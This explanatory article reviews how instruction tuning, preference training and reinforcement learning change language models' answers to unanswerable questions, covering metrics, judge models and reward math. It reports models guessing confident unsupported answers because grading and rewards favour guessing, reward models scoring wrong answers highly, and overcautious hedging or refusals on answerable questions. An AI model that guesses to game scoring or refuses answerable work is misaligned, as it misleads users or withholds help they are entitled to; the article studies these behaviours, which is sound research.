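# How instruction tuning and preference training change answers to unanswerable questions

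## Unanswerable questions, training stages and how responses are scored

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and one of its main uses is answering questions. Some questions have no valid answer. An example is "When did George Orwell write 'The Adventures of Tom Sawyer'?", because Mark Twain wrote the book. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked this question to OLMo 7B Instruct, a small assistant model from the Allen Institute for AI, which replied that Orwell began the novel in 1938, finished it in 1939 and published it in June 1938.

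That reply is an unsupported answer, meaning a definite answer to a question that has none. A response abstains if it does not commit to an answer, whether it says the answer is unknown, corrects the premise or asks for missing information. Pointing out that Twain wrote the book would have been an abstention.

AI assistants start as text predictors, and developers then train them further in several stages. Researchers have tried to measure whether those stages make unsupported answers more or less common. Their results depend a good deal on which questions they ask and how they score the replies.

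### Kinds of unanswerable question

Kirichenko and colleagues collected 20 datasets and sorted the unanswerable questions in them into six kinds.

| Kind | Why there is no valid answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer, and more detail would not help | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did Orwell write "Tom Sawyer"? |
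| Missing context | The situation described lacks a needed detail | A counselor advised Betty and James. Who wants to major in STEM? |
| Unclear intent | The question does not show what the user means | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal viewpoint | Who is the most innovative contemporary inventor? |
| Outdated | The answer may have changed since the model's training data ends | What is a current TV season's audience score? |

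Questions with missing context or unclear intent are underspecified, and the user can fix them by adding detail. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The model can easily calculate the dose once it knows the dog's weight, but a guess could do harm. By contrast, no extra detail from the user would make a question about the 2050 Olympics answerable.

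The mix of unanswerable questions varies a lot between datasets. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early dataset, SelfAware, with 1,032 questions from sites such as Quora that three analysts all judged unanswerable. In a sample of 100, the team counted 27 matters of personal preference, 25 open scientific debates, 23 philosophical questions, 15 speculations about the future and 10 arithmetic problems with too many variables. There is no separate category for false premises. A model could probably do well on SelfAware by recognising the typical wording of big open questions, and still answer a question with a false premise, such as when Orwell wrote "Tom Sawyer". People also make mistakes in deciding which questions are unanswerable. Two volunteers who sorted 100 SelfAware questions averaged about 85% on the same F1 score that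 Yin and colleagues used for models.

A different problem arises when a question has a valid answer that the model has not learned, such as the birthplace of an obscure footballer. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), separates these limits of model knowledge from defects in the query itself. Its third category, refusals based on safety or other human values, is a separate subject. The survey also found that most existing benchmarks cover only one of these categories, so a study of "abstention" may include only questions about obscure facts.

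The distinction matters for before-and-after comparisons. Whether a model should abstain on an obscure fact depends on what it has learned, so the right response can differ between models, or between versions of one model, while the right response to the Orwell question is the same for all of them.

Labels do not always follow this distinction. Outdated questions are hard to place, since a valid answer exists but the model could not have seen it. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built matched pairs of questions that differ in one phrase. For ambiguity, they asked when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year 2006 to identify the film. For limits of knowledge, they asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, then replaced the title with *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. By the definitions above, the *Starlight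 Reverie* question belongs under false premises instead, because there is no author for a model to learn about.

### Training stages

Developers first train a **base model** to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Given a question, the model continues the text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, illustrates this with a small base model that continues an instruction as if it were an unfinished passage. After the Orwell question, a base model might write either an answer or further quiz questions.

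**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)**, or instruction tuning, comes next. Developers pair example prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses. At this stage, the model learns to reply to a question instead of continuing its text.

**Preference training** uses judgments of which response is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same prompt, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those rankings as a single score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise the score. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write the quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts and responses, as

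R(q, o) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here R is the reward model's score for response o to prompt q. The KL term measures how far the model in training, π, has moved from a reference model, π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty keeps the model producing the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately. Raters' preferences enter through R, including any preference for direct answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same kind of comparisons, without a reward model.

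**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** replaces the learned score with an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a solution matches the answer key. Liu and colleagues drop the KL term in this setting because a fixed rule does not lose accuracy on unfamiliar text.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes the training stages of one open model, OLMo 2 1B. SFT starts from the model at the end of base training, DPO starts from the final SFT model, and two rounds of RLVR on mathematics and similar checkable tasks follow. For some open models, the developers have released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage. Researchers can put the same questions to each checkpoint and trace a change in the answers to the stage between two checkpoints, but they can't separate the effect of that stage's method from the effect of its data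 this way.

The order of training stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes Apertus 1.5 8B, which went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage, in that order. It also covers a line of OLMo 3 7B models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT. A finding about "the effect of DPO" in one model family may therefore concern a model trained quite differently from a DPO model in another.

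### Recall, precision and false refusals

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, and the model abstains on 60 of the unanswerable ones and 15 of the answerable ones.

- Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains: 60/100 = 0.60.
- Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions: 60/(60 + 15) = 0.80.
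- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.80 × 0.60/(0.80 + 0.60) ≈ 0.69.
- The false-refusal rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains: 15/100 = 15%.

Recall alone gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. A comparison with two extreme models on the same 200 questions shows that F1 helps less than one might expect.

| Behavior | Recall | Precision | F1 | False refusals |
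|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Refuses everything | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 100% |
| Abstains on 10 unanswerable questions and nothing else | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0% |

A model that refuses every question comes within 0.02 of a fairly good one on F1. Precision and F1 also change with the mix of questions. SelfAware has 2,337 answerable questions and 1,032 unanswerable ones, and on that mix the same 60% and 15% abstention rates would give an F1 of about 0.62, against 0.47 for refusing everything. Recall and the false-refusal rate do not depend on the mix, so together they are the safest pair to compare across studies. Kirichenko and colleagues concentrate on recall because precision was close to 1 for most models on most of their datasets. This is reasonable for ranking finished assistants but riskier for comparing training stages, since a stage may raise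 abstention on answerable and unanswerable questions at once.

The pattern in the table's last row occurs in practice. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) tested a model called Jev on multiple-choice medical questions, 162 of which had "I don't know or cannot answer" as the correct choice. Jev picked that option 18 times and was right 17 times, for a precision of 94% and a recall of 10.5%. Some of the misses are debatable. On 100 questions about a fictional organ, Jev chose "None of the above" 38 times. The scoring counts this as a failure, although it does reject the medical answers offered.

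*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests software agents on two versions of each task, one sound and one with a single defect. An agent gets credit only if it acts on the sound version and abstains on the defective one. An agent that always acts or always abstains therefore scores 0%, and one that chooses between acting and abstaining at random can score at most 25%.

The term "abstention recall" can also mislead because it has two meanings. Wen and colleagues add to the denominator every answerable question that the model got wrong, because they think it should have abstained on those too. If the model in the example answered 25 of the answerable questions incorrectly, its recall by their formula would fall from 0.60 to 60/125 = 0.48, even though it treated unanswerable questions the same way. A model that learns more facts would score higher by this formula without abstaining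 more often.

### How a judge model labels responses

Calculating any of these figures requires labeling each response as an abstention or not. Early studies used mechanical rules. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) used a list of phrases such as "Unanswerable", "IDK" and "Answer not in context". Yin and colleagues compared parts of each response with a set of uncertain sentences, and counted anything with a similarity above 0.75 as an abstention. Such rules suit short, formulaic replies, but would tend to miss "Leopards don't have wings", which is a good response to a question about how fast winged leopards fly.

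In most recent work, a second language model, known as an LLM judge, scores the responses. Kirichenko and colleagues give their judge, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the question, the response and a description of what abstention looks like for each kind of question, and it must output "Yes" or "No". *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same rules for false premises and underspecified questions.

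Judges' agreement with human labels is good but uneven. On a hand-labelled sample, Kirichenko and colleagues' judge was 88% accurate and caught 83% of the true abstentions. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports 96.33% for its own judge. Judges can also fail to return a verdict. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how wording affects LLM judges, one judge gave no verdict on a quarter of the items in a relevance task, while another gave a verdict on every item with identical prompts.

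Comparisons between training stages depend less on the judge's average accuracy than on whether it is equally accurate at each stage. Kirichenko and colleagues checked their judge on responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, both finished assistants, so the 88% accuracy is weak evidence of how well it judges the looser text of a base model. Their prompt also includes a label showing whether the question calls for abstention. Although the prompt includes a warning that this label may be noisy, the judge could still be more willing to count a borderline response as an abstention when abstaining is correct, which would inflate every model's recall.

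Hedged answers are also difficult to score. A hedge is a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" that marks an answer as uncertain without withholding it. The instructions of Kirichenko and colleagues count an answer with enough caveats as an abstention, and for outdated questions they explicitly accept an approximate answer with a disclaimer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues instead count an agent as failing if it hedges in words but still carries out the action. Under the looser rule, a training stage that only taught a model to add disclaimers would appear to improve abstention.

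### Comparing a base model with its tuned versions

The hardest comparison to make fairly is between a base model and any model trained from it. A tuned model is trained to take questions in a chat template, the fixed markup that separates the user's turn from the model's. A base model has no set format for questions, so its response depends on the text around the question.

Liu, Chen and colleagues measured how often base models answered 500 mathematics problems rather than merely continuing the text, using GPT-4o-mini to label the outputs. Llama and DeepSeek base models answered more often inside a suitable template, while Qwen2.5 base models answered every time without one. Accuracy also varied widely with the prompt. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.2% with the bare question, 23.8% with four worked examples before it, and 0.0% inside one popular template.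 The team suspects that Qwen's developers included question-and-answer text in pretraining. If so, some "base" models have already learned part of how to act as assistants, and comparing them with their tuned versions will understate the effect of tuning.

Base models are usually given a few solved examples in the prompt, but these also show the model whether abstaining is an option. *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* (2022) used this deliberately by including some examples with "I don't know" or "?" as the answer, then cut the output where the model began a new question of its own. Yin and colleagues found that instructions and examples improved the F1 of davinci, a base GPT-3 model, by 27.96% over asking directly, and narrowed the gap between davinci and its instruction-tuned counterparts. The measured effect of tuning therefore depends on which prompt the base model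 received.

Giving base and tuned models an identical prompt does not guarantee a fair comparison. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), a study of a different task, deliberately used identical prompts, then acknowledged that this might handicap the tuned models and retested 21 of them in their own chat formats.

Tuned models are also sensitive to wording. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding "Unknown" as a third option to true-or-false questions led models to abstain on 34.5% of them and cut accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, so the models abstained on many questions they had answered correctly without that option. The same change made little difference on multiple-choice questions. But checkpoints from SFT onward can share one chat format, so a change between SFT and DPO, or between DPO and RLVR, is easier to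 interpret than a change between the base model and SFT.

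## What each training objective rewards when no answer is correct

Each stage of training optimises a different quantity, which largely determines whether that stage should make abstention more or less common. Tuning starts from a base model that already invents things. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove that this happens even if the pretraining text has no errors in it. Any language model can be used to classify statements as true or false, by checking whether it gives each one more than some threshold probability. The model's rate of false output is at least about twice that classifier's error rate. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the classifier does badly on them, and if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.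 The result assumes well-calibrated probabilities, which pretraining encourages and later stages may not preserve. Because base models already invent things, a high rate of unsupported answers after tuning isn't enough to show that tuning caused them.

### Imitating demonstrations

SFT raises the probability of the demonstrated responses. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 questions that look alike to the model, and the demonstrations abstain on 20 of them. If the model abstains on such questions with probability a, the relevant part of the training loss is

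−20 log a − 980 log(1 − a)

which is smallest at a = 0.02. A base model that abstained on 10% of these questions would come down to 2%, and one that never abstained would go up to 2%. The model can do better than this only if it can tell the 20 apart from the rest.

In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that a correct demonstration can teach a model to guess. His example was a training question asking for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". This teaches a base model that has the fact to state what it knows, but it teaches a model without the fact to produce a film title anyway. The people who write demonstrations cannot avoid this, because they don't know what the model knows. If they answer "I don't know" when the model has the fact, they train it to withhold information. Schulman considered failing to question a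 premise a similar error to failing to express uncertainty. He recommended demonstrations that challenge premises, but expected imitation to teach only the behavior, and reinforcement learning to teach when to use it.

Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) restated the argument at length, and readers objected in the comments. One cited a figure in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-authored, showing that SFT models made things up less than either the base model or the RLHF models. That figure covers tasks where the prompt supplies the text to work from, while Goldberg's argument is about questions the model must answer from memory. Another reader asked why training that updates all of a model's weights would not add the missing fact.

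Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that fine-tuning does teach a model new facts, but slowly and with a loss of accuracy on other questions. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each factual question 170 times with varying example prompts, and called a fact unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell almost linearly with the number of unknown facts it learned. After long training on unknown facts alone, accuracy on test questions that the base model had reliably answered was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from training, which they took as a sign that the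 model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge.

Another experiment retrained the model after replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". The retrained model answered 58.7% of test questions, with 61.8% accuracy on those, while the ordinary version answered every question, with 43.0% accuracy. The retrained model therefore got about 36% of all questions right, so its extra caution reduced the number of correct answers by roughly seven per hundred questions.

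Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the habit more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They hypothesized that a model which cannot work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions learns the best single "blind guess" for all of them, and gives that guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three versions of TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

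| Training labels | Response to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | Mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions | Mostly "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random | No more "I don't know" than on familiar questions |

The last two rows show that the number of abstaining demonstrations matters less than which questions they are attached to. In a multiple-choice version, the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, and the model shifted toward answering B or C on unfamiliar test questions.

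*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) complicates the reading of Gekhman and colleagues' result. The team reproduced the drop on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where accuracy on facts the model knew beforehand fell by about 15 percentage points. They then compared Schulman's explanation, that the model learns a habit of answering without knowledge, with two others, that new facts use up limited storage and that they interfere with similar facts already stored. To do this, they taught the model up to a million invented locations. Some had name-like labels such as "Bergadena", built from pieces of real place names, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If Schulman's explanation were right, both kinds should do the same damage. At a million facts, the name-like labels lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the random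 identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4. With 10,000 facts, the damage rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the labels became more name-like.

This is good evidence that interference, rather than a learned habit, explains most of the lost facts. Schulman's claim about guessing remains largely untested, because the test measured accuracy on questions with known answers. A model trained on a million random identifiers might well name a country for any identifier it sees, and this test would not detect that.

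*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the claim. The researchers took 3,468 ordinary instruction-tuning examples and removed every factual claim that the base model, Qwen 3 4B, could not consistently recall. When asked for biographies of 500 people, a model trained on the original examples refused 4 times, while one trained on the edited examples refused 252 times. The biographies that the second model did write had a higher share of supported claims (56.2%, compared with 36.0%) but only half as many supported claims in total. Refusals also rose on UnknownBench, whose questions include false premises and invented concepts, although the editing had targeted only obscure facts. One weakness is that the model doing the editing could write a refusal when too little of an answer was left, so the edited data may also have contained more examples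 of refusals.

SFT should move a model's abstention rate on a given kind of question toward the rate in the demonstrations for questions that the model represents similarly. Adding "I don't know" answers to the demonstrations at random should raise false refusals about as much as it raises abstention recall.

### Learning from comparisons

The usual way to turn raters' comparisons into scores, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that raters prefer response o₁ to response o₂ with probability

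1 / (1 + exp(−[R(q, o₁) − R(q, o₂)]))

A gap of 1 point then means that raters choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a gap of 0 means they split evenly. Reinforcement learning maximises this score minus β times the KL penalty, normally with the SFT model as the reference. The best policy for that objective is

π*(o | q) = π_ref(o | q) · exp(R(q, o)/β) / Z(q)

where Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see what this does to abstention, suppose there are only two possible responses to an unanswerable question, an abstention with score R_A and an unsupported answer with score R_U. The reference model abstains with probability a₀ and the new model with probability a. The objective becomes

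a·R_A + (1 − a)·R_U − β[a log(a/a₀) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − a₀))]

and setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives

log(a/(1 − a)) = log(a₀/(1 − a₀)) + (R_A − R_U)/β

At its optimum, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies the odds of abstaining rather than giving an unsupported answer by exp((R_A − R_U)/β), where R_A and R_U are the rewards for the two responses and β is the weight of the penalty. If the model starts out abstaining 40% of the time and β is 0.5, abstention falls to about 8% when the unsupported answer scores 1 point higher and rises to about 83% when the abstention scores 1 point higher. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum by fitting the preference formula with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give a response.

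Preference training increases abstention if raters prefer abstentions to unsupported answers, and reduces it if they prefer direct answers. Even a slight preference can have a large effect when β is small. If raters choose the unsupported answer only 55% of the time, abstention at the optimum still falls from 40% to about 8% when β = 0.1. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

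*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models inherit the bias. But raters may also favor the unsupported answer because they miss the problem with the question. Suppose raters prefer the correction 90% of the time when they notice a false premise, and the direct answer 90% of the time when they miss it. If 40% notice, the correction wins 42% of comparisons, and at β = 0.5 abstention falls from an initial 40% to about 26%. If 60% notice, abstention rises from the same starting point to about 56%. The same raters could therefore raise abstention on obviously open questions, such as who will host the 2050 Olympics, and lower it on false premises that take some knowledge to spot.

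Schulman also objected that a ranking shows which answer raters prefer but not how much better it is. In the formula above, the gap in scores reflects how often raters agree, so an invented release date and an invented drug dose get the same score if equal shares of raters believe them. Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, described RLHF as a series of proxies for the real goal, any of which can move the result further from it. Lambert, in course slides on RLHF, adds that optimising a learned reward tends to improve performance on the true objective at first and then worsen it. Kang and colleagues found one way this can happen. They trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct, and on unfamiliar questions these models defaulted to the typical score of their unfamiliar training examples. If those examples were all correct answers,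 the models gave high scores to wrong answers on unfamiliar questions.

The reference model also limits what preference training can do. If SFT leaves abstention at 0.1%, a 1-point reward advantage for abstaining at β = 0.5 raises it to only about 0.7%. Goldberg noted that, in practice, if a model never produces "I don't know", the trainer has no such answers to reward, so some supervised training on them may have to come first.

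For each kind of question, abstention should rise from the SFT model to the preference-trained model if abstaining earns more reward than answering, and fall if it earns less. A uniform fall across all kinds would suggest that raters or reward models favor direct answers in general, while a fall only on questions with hard-to-spot defects would suggest that raters are missing those defects.

### Checking only the final answer

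RLVR usually gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected reward of p, while an abstention gets 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above 0. Other reward rules change the value of p at which guessing and abstaining have the same expected reward.

| Reward for correct / wrong / abstaining | Average reward of a guess | Guessing is better when | If no answer can be right |
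|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | p | p > 0 | Tie |
| 2 / −3 / −3 | 5p − 3 | p > 0 | Tie |
| 2 / −3 / 0 | 5p − 3 | p > 0.6 | Abstaining is better |

Kang and colleagues trained models with two rules, one that scored abstaining the same as an error and one that scored it higher. On unfamiliar questions, the models increasingly guessed under the first rule and increasingly abstained under the second. Goldberg had already proposed a reward of the second kind, with a high score for correct answers, a medium-low score for abstaining and a strongly negative score for mistakes, and warned that it would be hard to get right.

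On a question with no valid answer, a checker that gives every response 0 pushes the model neither toward answering nor toward abstaining. The pressure comes from answerable questions. Suppose a model gives eight responses to a hard mathematics problem: one correct answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions. GRPO, a common RLVR method, compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.125. The correct response is 0.875 above average, and the other seven are each 0.125 below it. These differences sum to +0.25 for the six attempts and −0.25 for the two abstentions, so the update favors attempting an answer. If all eight responses earn 0, they all equal the average, and the update favors neither.

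RLVR should reduce abstention if the model sometimes abstains on training questions that it could sometimes get right. The effect should be smaller if abstaining earns more than a wrong answer. We can't use this argument to predict how RLVR would affect a model that already attempts every training question.

### From training questions to unanswerable ones

Most questions in an RLVR dataset have an answer key, and most SFT demonstrations give an answer. A model that answers only answerable questions would therefore do about as well in training as one that answers everything, so a model's behavior on unanswerable questions depends on how it generalizes.

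In the position paper *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) argues that models carry the always-answer policy over from training to other tasks. In Ravikumar's account, training that rewards only correct outcomes selects against declining everywhere, so the model keeps committing to answers when it should decline. Ravikumar's main example is another team's experiment, in which reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics increased invented tool use in tests where no suitable tool was available, although the training contained no tools. The example shows that a habit learned in training can affect behavior on very different tasks. It is less clear that the habit was always answering, because the other team traced the effect to damage in the model's internal representation of which tools are reliable.

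Kang and colleagues' fallback effect could also lead models to answer unanswerable questions when the content is unfamiliar. Their test questions all had answers, but *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of invented concepts, found that models behave much the same on concepts that don't exist as on rare ones. A model that has learned to guess about obscure novels would then also guess about a made-up novel. The effect probably doesn't extend to every kind of unanswerable question. Orwell and "Tom Sawyer" are both very familiar, and the false premise comes from combining them. The question about which of Betty and James wants to major in STEM contains nothing unfamiliar and is only missing a detail. If unfamiliarity is what matters, training a model to say "I don't know" about obscure facts should help a lot with invented names and much less with false premises about famous people or with underspecified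 questions.

### Grading and the choice of models

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of benchmark scoring, which is not part of any single training stage. Most benchmarks give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure always scores at least as well as one that abstains. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Developers choose data, methods and models partly by these scores, so they end up favoring models that guess.

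Researchers tested abstention on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 on a scale that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. These figures imply that the share of wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. A developer looking only at accuracy would reject the change. To address this, the researchers propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention scores 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3.

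The formal result does not directly cover questions with no valid answer. Its proof assumes that the grader accepts some answer other than an abstention, and if the grader accepts none, guessing and abstaining both score 0. The argument still partly applies, because a model is rarely certain that a question is unanswerable. Let u be the model's probability that there is no answer, and p its chance of being right if there is one. A guess then has an expected score of (1 − u)p, which is higher than the 0 for abstaining even when u is 0.99. If the benchmark includes unanswerable questions and gives a point for abstaining on them, abstaining has an expected score of u, and with p = 0.5 it becomes the better choice once u exceeds one third. The reward for guessing on unanswerable questions therefore comes from benchmarks that leave such questions out or give no credit for spotting them, not from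 binary grading alone.

A second objection is that benchmark scores are not a training loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, blames "training and evaluation procedures" together in its abstract, and co-author Santosh Vempala said in a talk of the same name that post-training penalizes "I don't know" as much as an error. That is true of RLVR with a 1-or-0 reward, but it is true of preference training only if raters judge that way, and the Nature paper lists RLHF among the effective ways of reducing false output. In its post about the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The remaining argument is that developers select models that score well on benchmarks, but this pressure is not overwhelming. The Nature paper notes that OpenAI's o4-mini slightly beats GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA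 accuracy while making many more errors, yet OpenAI released the more cautious GPT-5-mini afterwards.

Some evidence also counts against the remedy. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested stated scoring rules on 12 checkpoints of small open models, using answerable questions. Adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. These models responded to the reply format and hardly at all to the threshold. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, so the failure may be partly due to model size. But when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

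## Comparisons of released base and tuned models

The simplest way to test these predictions is to ask a base model and the assistant its developer made from it the same questions, since this requires no new training. Most of the early evidence came from such pairs.

### Invented content and false premises

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for SFT and ranked responses for the reward model. Raters also checked responses to "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarizing an article, and marked any that contained information missing from the prompt. OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, gives the rates of such responses for all model sizes combined.

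| Model | Responses with invented content |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 41.4% |
| SFT | 7.8% |
| InstructGPT (RLHF) | 17.2% |

The paper reports a slightly higher figure for InstructGPT, 21%. With either figure, SFT reduced invented content by about four fifths, and the RLHF model produced more than twice as much of it as the SFT model.

The raters' instructions may explain part of that difference. Raters put helpfulness above truthfulness when they labeled training data, and put truthfulness first only in the final evaluation. A reward model trained on those labels could score a fuller response with an invented detail higher than a sparser one without it.

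But two features of the experiment make it hard to be confident that RLHF was the cause. First, each response got a single yes-or-no mark, so a longer response had more chances to fail, and the SFT demonstrations were short (38 tokens on average for the contractor-written prompts that made up most of the set). Second, the RLHF models did not start from the SFT model in the table. Ouyang and colleagues trained that model for 16 passes over the demonstrations, but started RLHF from a separate model trained for only 2 passes, with some pretraining text mixed in.

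Closed-domain tasks have valid responses, so they don't measure abstention. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt models into popular errors, comes closer. A typical question is whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Specially trained models judged whether each response was true, and whether it was both true and informative. A response such as "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative, so the gap between the two scores gives a rough rate of noncommittal responses. For the largest models, the published scores imply these rates:

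| Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six example questions with answers | 3% | 24% | 2% |
| The same, plus an instruction to say "I have no comment" unless certain | 20% | 65% | 30% |

On TruthfulQA, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made noncommittal responses much more common, but under the plain prompt they almost disappeared again in InstructGPT. InstructGPT also gave fewer false answers than the SFT model (29% against 49%). Nearly all TruthfulQA questions have an answer, so the change was mostly an improvement. The same drop in noncommittal responses would be harmful on unanswerable questions, but TruthfulQA can't show whether it happened there.

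The reading test SQuAD 2.0 includes unanswerable questions, for which the correct response was "Not in background." With no worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 64.3, the SFT model 57.7 and InstructGPT 59.9. With four worked passages, GPT-3 and InstructGPT scored almost the same, at 69.8 and 69.9. The scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, so a correct but wordy answer loses points, and they combine answerable and unanswerable questions.

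Ouyang and colleagues described how InstructGPT handled false premises but reported no rates. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer but offered several theories, including that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that few training prompts contained false premises and that the models generalized poorly to them. They thought that deliberately collecting difficult examples could greatly reduce the problem.

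The socks example doesn't show that tuning made the problem worse, because GPT-3 also accepted the premise and wrote about tasting enlightenment. The explanation is still plausible, and it might also apply to underspecified questions. The contractors skipped prompts whose task was very unclear, so the training data probably had few cases where the best response was to ask for more detail.

The paper also describes the opposite fault, too much hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say accurately. Ouyang and colleagues partly attribute this to their instruction that raters should reward epistemic humility. InstructGPT had therefore learned to sound uncertain without learning to check premises. The guidelines for the final evaluation do distinguish between expressing uncertainty and correcting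 a false premise. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should refute the premise and not say "It's not totally clear".

### Open questions and the SelfAware result

Yin and colleagues made the first broad comparison on questions that have no answer, testing 20 models on SelfAware. They drew the answerable questions from three existing datasets, choosing those closest in meaning to the unanswerable ones so that topic alone would not reveal whether a question had an answer. Each GPT-3 and InstructGPT model received the questions in three forms: alone, with a note that "The answer is unknown" is an acceptable reply, and after three answerable and three unanswerable worked examples.

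Instruction tuning helped in every model family tested. The InstructGPT models had higher F1 scores than their GPT-3 counterparts. Alpaca and Vicuna, which outside groups had made from Meta's LLaMA base models, also beat the originals, and Vicuna with 13 billion parameters beat LLaMA with 65 billion. Among models given no worked examples, GPT-4 did best, scoring 75.5% on a sample of 100 questions, compared with 84.9% for the two human volunteers. The volunteers' most common error was to treat unanswerable questions as answerable, which they did for more than a fifth of them. Their recall was 78% and 77%, while their precision was 92% and 96%.

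The direction of the result is believable because raters can easily see that most SelfAware questions are open. Its size is harder to trust, mainly because of the scoring, which compares responses with 16 uncertain sentences. These include "There is no scientific evidence" and "There is no concrete answer to this question". InstructGPT's response about socks closely matches both, so it would probably count as an abstention. Yin and colleagues checked the method on 100 responses and found that it caught 85% of the uncertain ones with no false alarms. But they only tested whether it detects uncertain wording, and a tuned model can use such wording and then answer anyway.

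The prompts may also have favored tuned models. Yin and colleagues compared LLaMA with Alpaca and Vicuna using only the prompt format that offers "The answer is unknown" as a possible reply. A model trained to follow instructions should use that reply more often, even if it is no better at spotting unanswerable questions.

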